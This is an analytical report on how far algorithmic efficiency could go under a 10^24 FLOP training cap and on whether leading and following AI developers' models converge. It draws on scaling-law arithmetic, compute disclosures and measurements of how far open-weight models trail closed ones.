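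### Moving the starting point from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so the first step of the estimate now needs revision. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

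If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP matches a human expert, machine training is 2 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, rather than 4 or 5. Given the plausible range for the brain's compute, this gap could be anywhere from 0 to 4 orders of magnitude. The estimate for gains beyond human learning is still 4 to 10, so the total is 4 to 14, with a midpoint of 9.

That calculation starts from a doubtful condition. Davidson and Houlden chose 10²⁸ FLOP for a system that could replace every researcher at an AI company, and McCandlish did not claim that any Claude model can do that. Current models beat most experts at some tasks and fail at others that a new employee would handle easily. The full reduction of two orders of magnitude is justified only if a system that could replace every researcher needs no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

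According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the distance 2.5 orders of magnitude. He also suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one's output, in which case the smaller model's own FLOP count leaves out part of what went into it. The disclosure also covers only one company. McCandlish can't see other developers' figures but believes, according to IT之家, that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so they may have further to go.

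McCandlish's figure changes the estimate of how close developers are to the limit, but not the estimate of the limit itself. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP where forecasters had expected 10²⁸, either developers have already covered part of the distance to the limit or that distance was always shorter than forecasters thought. In either case, the most capable model that 10²⁴ FLOP could ever produce stays the same.

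The figure matters more for policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, so some of the most capable models could fall below the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. backslashN is more pessimistic and concludes that treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters may already be close to failing, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He guesses that even a developer with this year's improvements would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's strict threshold, to match Fable 5.0.

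### Applying the range to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Multiplying a cap by the estimated possible gain gives the effective compute of the best possible run under that cap, measured against the methods used to train the machine in the first column.

| Machine used for the comparison | Orders to match human learning | Orders in total | Effective compute at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP, Forethought's GPT-6 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 10³³ to 10³⁹ |
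| 10²⁸ FLOP, Davidson and Houlden | 2 to 6 | 6 to 16 | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper figure for most 2026 Claude models | 0 to 4 | 4 to 14 | 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ |

Each row uses a different reference method, so the values in the last column can't be compared with each other. It is easier to compare the best possible run with a person. On the central estimate, the cap equals the computation in a human lifetime, so a method as efficient as human learning would train a system to roughly expert level with 10²⁴ FLOP. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, efficiency could improve by a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the machine run, so it doesn't need McCandlish's figure.

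The result depends on how much compute the brain uses in a lifetime. If it uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap allows a hundredth of that, and the best run would be 2 to 8 orders of magnitude beyond an expert. If it uses 10²² FLOP, the range is 6 to 12. If the high brain figure is right and so is the sceptic's lowest estimate, 1 order of magnitude beyond human learning, the best run would fall an order of magnitude short of an expert. So the human comparison makes it likely that 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for human-level ability in principle, but doesn't prove it.

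Applying these gains at 10²⁴ FLOP also assumes that they are as large as in the bigger runs used for comparison. That would not be true of improvements whose size depends on scale.

Under the Chinchilla law, reaching the top of the range would improve text prediction little more than reaching the bottom. In the version of the law that depends only on compute, an ordinary run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.10 nats per token. An effective compute of 10²⁸ would lower it to 0.05 and one of 10³⁸ to 0.001, so the last ten orders of magnitude of efficiency would reduce loss by less than 0.05 nats per token. If a model near the ceiling were vastly more capable than people, most of the difference would probably have to come from learning by trial, or from data better than anything people have written.

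### Whether gains dry up when compute is frozen

A high ceiling matters only if developers can get near it with fixed compute. Davidson and Houlden measure the returns to research by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. They start with Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition. They raise it to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because there would be no new scales at which to find easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because ideas get harder to find.

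In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. It drops below 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude of progress if the ceiling is 11 orders away, and after about 0.7 if the ceiling is 4 orders away. Progress would therefore begin to slow long before it reached the limit, though they warn that their assumption about how r falls could easily be very wrong in either direction. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that such self-driven acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

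The starting value of r may also be too high, because researchers measured past gains while training runs were growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times.

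To measure progress under frozen compute, the company should instead run the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. Suppose the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model. The gain is a factor of 2.5, about three quarters as much progress on a logarithmic scale. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, which would give compute little time to grow in between and keep the bias small. He calls on companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

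His argument addresses one source of error but leaves another. Even a perfect comparison at the 2025 budget uses methods that the company found while its experiments were growing, so it can't show how many new methods the company would have found after five years without growth. The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of that. Progress there slowed considerably, although the contestants were using ever smaller runs.

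Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to think that gains would continue under a cap that limits single training runs but not research. If most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP while some of them advanced the frontier, a company can make rapid progress without very large runs. But the runs may have grown while staying below that threshold, and Anthropic's total spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year. The disclosure is therefore much weaker evidence about progress under a treaty that also restricts experiments.

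For most purposes, the rate of progress therefore matters more than the ceiling. Ten years under a cap would bring a 14-fold gain at 1.3-fold a year, a 110-fold gain at 1.6-fold, and a gain of about 30,000-fold (4.5 orders of magnitude) at 2.8-fold, the rate measured while budgets were rising. Only the last of these gains would reach even the lowest total in the table. Developers could reach that total much sooner if AI systems speed up research as much as Davidson and Houlden expect, whose median estimate is an initial eightfold speedup.

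## Testing whether limits would bring leaders and followers together

A leader that approaches the efficiency ceiling has few improvements left to find, while a follower can still copy or rediscover many, so their models should become more alike. Researchers at MIT developed a version of this argument for developers that share the same methods but have unequal budgets. Under a training-compute cap, developers instead have equal budgets and unequal methods, and only part of the argument applies.

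### A growing budget against a constant one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that both start with $1,000 per training run, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer never spends more than that. The frontier developer spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that deliver 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year and from shared methods that raise effective compute 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor m of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the frontier developer's by a factor f of 3.57 × 3.92, or about 14. After t years the difference between their losses is

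loss gap = A × (mᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × (fᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the starting compute, and A and α are the 1070 and 0.155 of the compute-only loss formula. The irreducible loss cancels out because both developers predict the same kind of text. The formula gives these values:

| Years | Frontier developer's compute advantage | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.20 |
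| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion-fold | 0.01 |

The gap rises at first because the frontier developer pulls ahead while there is still plenty of loss to remove. Later it has almost none left to remove, and the meek developer keeps improving. Setting the slope of the gap to zero gives the turning point:

peak time = ln(ln f / ln m) / (α × ln(f/m))

At these growth rates, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. With the exponent of 0.057 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about 10 years, though the formula gives 9.1.

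The gap closes only because the meek developer's effective compute keeps growing. If chips and shared methods stopped improving, m would be 1, the meek developer's loss would never change, and the gap would rise towards 0.85 nats and stay there.

The gap also rises and falls when Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The frontier developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. However, they acknowledge that the gap between opponents in a contest might keep growing.

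### Measures that converge and measures that don't

The gap in loss has to close because loss has a floor. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask which other measures of performance behave the same way. They consider measures that change smoothly with effective compute and never fall as it rises. They call such a measure meek if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero whenever both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, however different their growth rates. Otherwise they call it mighty.

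Their simplest theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. As effective compute grows, both developers' scores approach the same limit, though the frontier developer's does so sooner, so the difference between them must shrink to zero.

A measure without an upper bound converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly. After t years, log compute has risen by t × log m for the meek developer and t × log f for the frontier developer. The ratio of these two quantities stays constant, but their difference keeps growing. Taking a second logarithm turns the constant ratio into a constant difference, which is 0.66 at the growth rates above, so a measure equal to log log C would leave a permanent gap. The theorem also assumes that the measure's slope against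 log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out curves that alternate forever between plateaus and jumps.

Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly. With natural logarithms, log log C is 4.0 at 10²⁴ FLOP and only 4.7 at 10⁴⁸ FLOP. So in practice, a measure converges if it has a maximum and usually doesn't otherwise. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

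Both kinds of measure can apply to the same ability. Suppose a model does a task step by step and fails if it gets any step wrong.

| Error rate per step | Success on 100-step tasks | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 69,314 steps |

If the meek developer cuts its error rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent while the frontier developer goes from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, the gap in their models' success rates on 100-step tasks shrinks from 54 percentage points to less than one. But the gap in the length of task each model can complete grows from about 600 steps to about 62,000.

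Fogelson and colleagues draw the same contrast with METR's data on software tasks, which measure a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. They assume that a meek developer matches the frontier at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and then holds its spending constant. With the constants they chose, the two developers' success rates on one-hour tasks differ by 26 points after five years and by 3 points after ten. But the frontier developer can manage tasks about 15 times as long as the meek developer can after five years, and about 200 times as long after ten.

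Which measure matters depends on what people want from the model. A software engineer who checks a coding agent's work every hour wants few failures within that hour and will eventually stop noticing the difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will notice it more each year. Chess engines may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat every human player, so the difference between engines stopped mattering long ago to anyone who only wants to beat people.

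### Equal budgets and unequal methods

Neither paper works out what happens when developers have equal budgets under a cap but use different methods. Fogelson and colleagues discuss secret methods only as a complication that might slow the meek developer down. The derivation below is original and applies their approach and the loss formula to the capped case.

Methods differ a great deal between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It estimates that small developers needed 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developer to reach the same score. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The compute figures for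 some proprietary models are outsiders' guesses, and a developer's advantage can include better data or help from a teacher model. Still, a tenfold lead in efficiency at equal compute is well within the range of these estimates.

Let both developers train with budget C. The follower has a compute-equivalent gain of G over a common reference method, and the leader's gain is λ times as large. Their effective compute is G × C and λ × G × C, so

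loss gap = A × (G × C)^(−α) × (1 − λ^(−α))

At a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a follower that uses the reference method (G = 1) has a reducible loss of 0.204 nats. A leader with a tenfold efficiency advantage (λ = 10) has a reducible loss 30 percent lower, so the gap is 0.06 nats. If both developers then improve their methods a thousandfold, the leader is still ten times as efficient, but the gap falls to 0.02 nats. An ideal observer would then need about 126 tokens of text to tell the two models apart, up from about 43.

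By other measures, the same tenfold lead doesn't shrink at all. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), finds that the length of task a model can complete rises roughly in proportion to effective compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, a tenfold lead means tasks 2.8 times as long. The table starts the follower at tasks of one hour. Playing strength in board games rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 models to play Hex, the increase was 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess.

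| Measure of a tenfold efficiency lead | At the start | After both gain a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in loss | 0.06 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Gap in playing strength | 500 Elo | 500 Elo |
| Follower's task length | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| Leader's task length | 2.8 hours | 65 hours |

The Elo gap stays constant because Elo is linear in the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this may be the natural scale for ability in general. They point to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single capability index that rises roughly linearly with log compute. If they are right, a tenfold lead in compute would add the same number of points on that index at every level of progress.

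The task-length figures are less certain. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the exponent from two families of models, inferred some of the task lengths from benchmark scores, and saw signs that the curve flattens at the top. Under the simple model of independent steps, a tenfold lead would make tasks only 1.4 times as long if errors per step fell at the same rate as reducible loss.

The gap between leader and follower closes on more measures when their efficiency ratio is constant than when their budgets diverge, as in the two MIT papers. With a constant ratio, the leader's log compute exceeds the follower's by log λ at every level, so the gap closes on any measure whose gain from each further tenfold increase in compute shrinks towards zero. The dividing line between measures that converge and those that don't is therefore near log C, far above the log log C of Fogelson's theorem. The square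 root of log C, for example, converges if the efficiency ratio is constant and diverges if budgets grow at different exponential rates.

The ratio may not stay constant, however. If the leader's methods improve faster than the follower's every year, their effective compute diverges as it does with unequal spending, and Fogelson's theorems apply with rates of improvement in place of rates of investment. Suppose two developers start level, and the leader's efficiency then grows 1.6-fold a year and the follower's 1.3-fold. Researchers have measured both rates in small runs at fixed compute. By the peak formula, the gap in loss would widen for 18 years before shrinking.

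A thousandfold gain could also take a long time. At the fixed-compute rate of 1.3-fold a year, it would take 26 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly rates of 3- to 60-fold, and it would take a little over six years at the lowest of these and under two at the highest.

### A ceiling that both developers reach

So far the calculation has assumed that efficiency can grow without limit. Now suppose that efficiency at budget C has a finite ceiling, G*. If both developers approach that ceiling, the effective compute of each approaches G* × C. A continuous measure (one without sudden jumps) then approaches the same value for both, and the gap closes.

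This also holds for measures with no upper bound. Task length could in principle grow forever, but if efficiency has a finite ceiling, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can't exceed the task length that G* × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute makes possible. The efficiency ceiling therefore limits these measures in the same way that a maximum score limits performance in Fogelson's first theorem.

Suppose the leader is one order of magnitude below the ceiling, the follower is two below it, and each halves that distance every five years. The leader's advantage falls from 10-fold to 3.2-fold after five years and 1.8-fold after ten. With Whitfill's exponent, the leader's tasks are 2.8 times as long as the follower's at the start, 1.7 times as long after five years and 1.3 times as long after ten.

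Games that can be played perfectly come close to a real example of a limit that lets followers catch up with leaders. In Hex, Jones's models gained 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute until they played perfectly, after which more compute did not improve them. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same pattern in other games, where strength rose steadily with the size of the network and levelled off only close to perfect play. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that ceilings on performance help smaller developers catch up. They give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, where a leader has almost nothing to gain because accuracy has been above 99 percent since the early 2000s.

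The task sets these ceilings, whereas the compute budget sets the efficiency ceiling, and perfect play on a hard task can require more compute than the budget allows. By Jones's fit, perfect Hex on a 9-by-9 board takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and each additional row and column multiplies that by seven. If the pattern continued far beyond the boards Jones tested, perfect play on a 19-by-19 board would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP with the same methods. Two developers under the cap could then become equally good on that board only by improving their methods.

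The convergence result holds only if both developers face the same ceiling, the follower keeps advancing towards it, both have equal data and equal compute for running the models, and enough time passes, none of which is guaranteed.

### When the ceilings differ

The efficiency ceiling depends on the data available to a developer. A company with millions of users, or with exclusive access to medical records or engineering logs, can reach a level that no method could reach on public text alone. A follower without such data would approach a lower ceiling, even with the same compute and equally good algorithms, leaving a permanent gap. A strong teacher model that the leader trained before the cap and keeps private has a similar effect.

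Two developers can also have equally good training methods but unequal chips for running their models. In Jones's experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute let a model play equally well with about 15 times less compute per move. A leader with the same model as its rival but 15 times as much compute per move would therefore play roughly as well as a model with ten times the training compute. A cap on training would not remove this advantage, and a leader with more chips can run more copies at once. Fogelson and colleagues expect the score gaps caused by unequal running compute to close on tests scored in percent, where extra attempts eventually stop helping. They leave open what happens to earnings when one company can take on more work.

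The derivation also treats effective compute as a single number, although developers divide it among abilities such as coding, mathematics and writing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models companies that split their investment among several abilities to win head-to-head comparisons. In one example with two developers and two fields, each developer has a fourfold advantage in a different field, and a stable outcome is for each to invest only in that field. Two such companies could be equally efficient overall and still have very different models. A cap might increase this pressure to specialise, since neither company would have enough compute to train a single model that leads in everything.

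A shared ceiling is most plausible for abilities such as school mathematics or competitive programming, which depend on public knowledge and checkable problems, and least plausible where progress depends on records that only one company holds.

### Secrecy and followers that stop advancing

Diminishing returns alone are not enough for a follower to catch up. Raman and colleagues prove that gaps close if returns to investment fall towards zero and lagging developers keep improving in proportion to how far they lag. Without the second condition, gaps can widen. If one developer's ability grows as the logarithm of its investment and another's as twice that logarithm, both face diminishing returns, but the gap between them keeps growing as they invest equal amounts.

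How fast a follower improves depends on its own research and on what it learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both into a simple model in which the follower's own research advances at a speed a and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap per unit of time. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap settles at

resting gap = (v − a)/δ

Gan applies this to an index of capability, but the same arithmetic works for efficiency measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose the leader improves 1.6-fold a year, or 0.20 orders of magnitude, and the follower could improve 1.3-fold on its own, or 0.11. If diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 50 percent a year, the leader's advantage settles at about 1.5-fold. If secrecy cuts that rate to 5 percent, the advantage settles at about 64-fold, even though each developer's own research proceeds at the same pace as before.

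Secrecy also delays the end of the process. A leader at the ceiling is in the same position as a leader that has halted, and Gan derives how long a follower would take to draw level with it:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here u is the ratio of what the follower gains from diffusion to what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops. For a follower that is six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, u is about 3.9, so about 80 percent of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader had kept its ideas secret, the same gap would take about 30 months to close. Both catch-up times are optimistic near a ceiling, because Gan's formula holds the follower's research speed constant, when that speed would actually fall as the follower also ran out of improvements.

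A leader is unlikely to keep its methods completely secret for long, but even partial secrecy makes a large difference in Gan's formula. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds that disclosure speeds up progress at the frontier, because others can then refine the best known solution piece by piece. Developers without access have to surpass that solution without seeing it. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements may protect particular facts but don't stop researchers from taking their general know-how to a new employer. Knowing that a result is possible also helps a follower, even if it doesn't know the method.

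Leaders may become more secretive as their models become more useful for research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. An internal model would speed up the leader's research and give followers nothing to study or train on.

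A follower also needs enough compute for experiments. In the model of research that Whitfill and colleagues use, if two developers' research inputs grow at the same rate but one always has more, their efficiencies settle at a constant ratio. With the estimates for OpenAI that the paper cites, ten times the experiment compute and ten times the research staff would lead to about nine times the efficiency, while ten times the experiment compute alone would lead to only about twice the efficiency. Under a cap on training runs, unequal research budgets would therefore still produce unequal efficiency, and the tenfold lead in the derivation could persist for as long as the difference in resources did.

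The model includes no ceiling on efficiency. If one exists, a developer with less compute could still approach it, provided that it has enough compute for the experiments that the remaining improvements require. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required had been doubling every year. A follower with few chips could therefore keep advancing for some time but still stop short of the ceiling.

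### A leader that arrives first and acts

Limits on efficiency may bring leaders and followers together too late to matter. On the estimates discussed earlier, the ceiling could be 4 to 14 orders of magnitude above the methods behind the 2026 Claude models. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, reaching it would take about 20 years at the low end of that range and about 69 at the high end. For most of that time the ceiling would do little to slow the leader, and the size of the gap would depend on how quickly methods spread and on research budgets.

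A long stall at the frontier doesn't show that the ceiling is near, either. In Gan's scenario, a follower secretly keeps working through a 36-month pause and overtakes the paused leader. The leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. The follower had caught up largely by absorbing the leader's ideas, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. A follower might likewise catch up while a leader is stuck on a plateau, then fall behind again once the leader finds a way past it.

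Even near a true ceiling, the leader stays ahead for some time before the follower catches up. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that halts today. If the follower's research compute keeps growing while the capability gap stays the same, it needs 8.6 months if the leader halts in one year and 5.7 months if the leader halts in two. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months if the leader halted today. These numbers illustrate one scenario and are not estimates for real countries or companies, but they suggest that equal resources greatly shorten the leader's time ahead without eliminating it.

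A leader could use a few months' lead to gain a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe commercial advantages that outlast a lead in performance, such as economies of scale and network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A company that reaches the ceiling first could sign up most customers before an equally good rival appears. It could also use its models to design better chips or collect data that nobody else has, which would give it a higher ceiling than the follower's. A government might use a temporary lead in hacking or weapons design to stop its rival from advancing at all, and the rival would then never catch up, even though the mathematics implies that it would.

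Gan's model can't determine whether such a lead would be decisive. It calculates how long the follower takes to catch up, and Gan has to assume separately how much the leader gains in that time. An evaluator also has to judge that gain separately, by comparing the expected lag with the time the leader would need to carry out a particular plan. If the plan takes two years and the lag is six months, the follower will probably catch up in time to respond, but if the plan takes a week, even a very short lag could let the leader finish first.

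### Contests that small differences decide

In a contest, a developer's result depends on its rival's ability as well as its own. Jones found that a Hex player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of the games. He compares this to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, whether it has two draws against one or two million against one million. Because only the ratio matters, progress that multiplies both sides' compute by the same factor doesn't change their chances of winning.

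By Jones's fit, a tenfold lead gives a 500 Elo advantage, or about 95 percent of games won. Both developers' win rates against a fixed opponent, such as a human champion, would converge on 100 percent. The leader would keep winning about 95 percent of games against the follower until one of them neared perfect play or the efficiency ceiling. Win rates are bounded in both cases, but Fogelson's theorem applies only to play against a fixed opponent, because it requires a score that depends on one developer's compute alone.

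Such a contest becomes fair only when the follower is very close to the leader. To keep the leader from winning more than 55 percent of games, the follower would have to reduce the leader's efficiency advantage to about 17 percent. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that advantage lowers loss by only about 0.005 nats, which few users would notice in ordinary writing or conversation.

Pilz and colleagues name trading and law as fields where AI models may compete directly, so that a small advantage in performance brings the developer of the best model a disproportionately large gain. Fogelson and colleagues give the extreme case, a government contract awarded to whichever model scores highest. A developer's reward jumps from nothing to the whole contract when its model overtakes the other, so the shared-ceiling result, which requires a continuous measure, does not apply. If the two models are nearly equal and the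 test is noisy, the follower will sometimes win. The large differences that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer also suggest that a follower's best run could beat a leader's average one. But if the test is precise and the leader stays slightly ahead, the leader wins the contract every time, however close the two models become.

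## Checking the argument against how followers have fared so far

An ideal test of convergence would follow two developers for several years. Both would train with the same number of FLOP, neither would learn from the other's models, and testers would score both developers' models on a scale with no maximum. Nobody has run that test, but people have often compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Closed models have led throughout, so the makers of open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for followers. However, most of these makers have less compute than the leaders, and some have probably trained on the leaders' output.

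### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models on its capability index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model's expected score on each benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The capability scale has no maximum, even though each benchmark does, because testers can keep adding harder benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score must exceed the older model's.

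In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between a closed model first reaching a given score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the public release of the weights of a model with the same score. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon Ergo 175. These lags show no clear trend from 2024 to 2026.

Other estimates cover particular abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data on task length.

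| Estimate | Date or period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | General | 93 days |

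AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but the lag has since narrowed. In its latest tests, it was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack, although AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

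Most of these figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Leading companies also leave some of their best models unreleased.

### Months behind and points behind

A lag measured in months can grow while the difference in capability stays the same. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, it matched Claude Fable 5.1 with a lag of 64 days. By December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. On that date, Kimi scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

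A given lag means a larger gap in capability when the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A six-month lag equals 7 points at the first rate and 3 at the second. So if a compute cap slowed the leader, a follower that stayed six months behind would be closer in capability, even if it copied no faster than before.

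The convergence argument is about capability, so the gap in points is the better test. On Epoch AI's index, the gap averaged about 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on September 1, 2026, but that is a single day's measurement, and new releases change the gap a good deal. These figures don't show a lasting trend in either direction.

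Mozilla's fit to METR's data is more favourable to convergence. It implies that the leading closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But some of their faster growth may have come from adopting reasoning methods that the leaders already had, and a follower can make that gain only once.

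### Convergence that comes from the test

On a benchmark with a maximum score, two models' scores can converge even when the leader's advantage hasn't changed. Mertens and colleagues fitted the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and found that ten times the training compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The table uses that figure to calculate the effect for a leader whose methods are always ten times as efficient as the follower's.

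| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

By the last row, most users would call the models equal, but the leader could still match the follower with a tenth of the compute. In practice the difference would disappear sooner, because many benchmarks contain a few questions with wrong official answers.

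Log-odds remove much of this distortion, and the study's results on that scale hint at real convergence. Ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among the major developers' smaller models, but only 0.47 among their larger ones. Taken at face value, a tenfold lead is worth less than half as much at the larger sizes. However, random errors in the guessed compute figures for large closed models would also flatten the fitted slope. The study had too few models to estimate how each company's advantage changed over time, so it can't show whether followers' methods have caught up.

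Benchmark scores have also made followers appear to have caught up when they had not. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored models on the tests people cared about in each period, with the period's best result set to 100. On the early tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programs, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, three months earlier, and the gap opened again on harder tests.

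Some of that catching up was real. OpenAI had spent much of the period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so followers were catching up with a leader that was barely advancing. One would expect this pattern near a limit, but the limit turned out to apply only to one way of training and using models.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new period. That trend is fragile because it is based on only three periods, each measured on different tests. The latest catch-up took 4.8 months if the period began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months if it began with GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

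### Fixed price and fixed size

Gundlach and colleagues checked their theory against data and got a mixed result. The gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. When they compared the best models with those of a fixed size, such as 7 billion parameters, the gap looked constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

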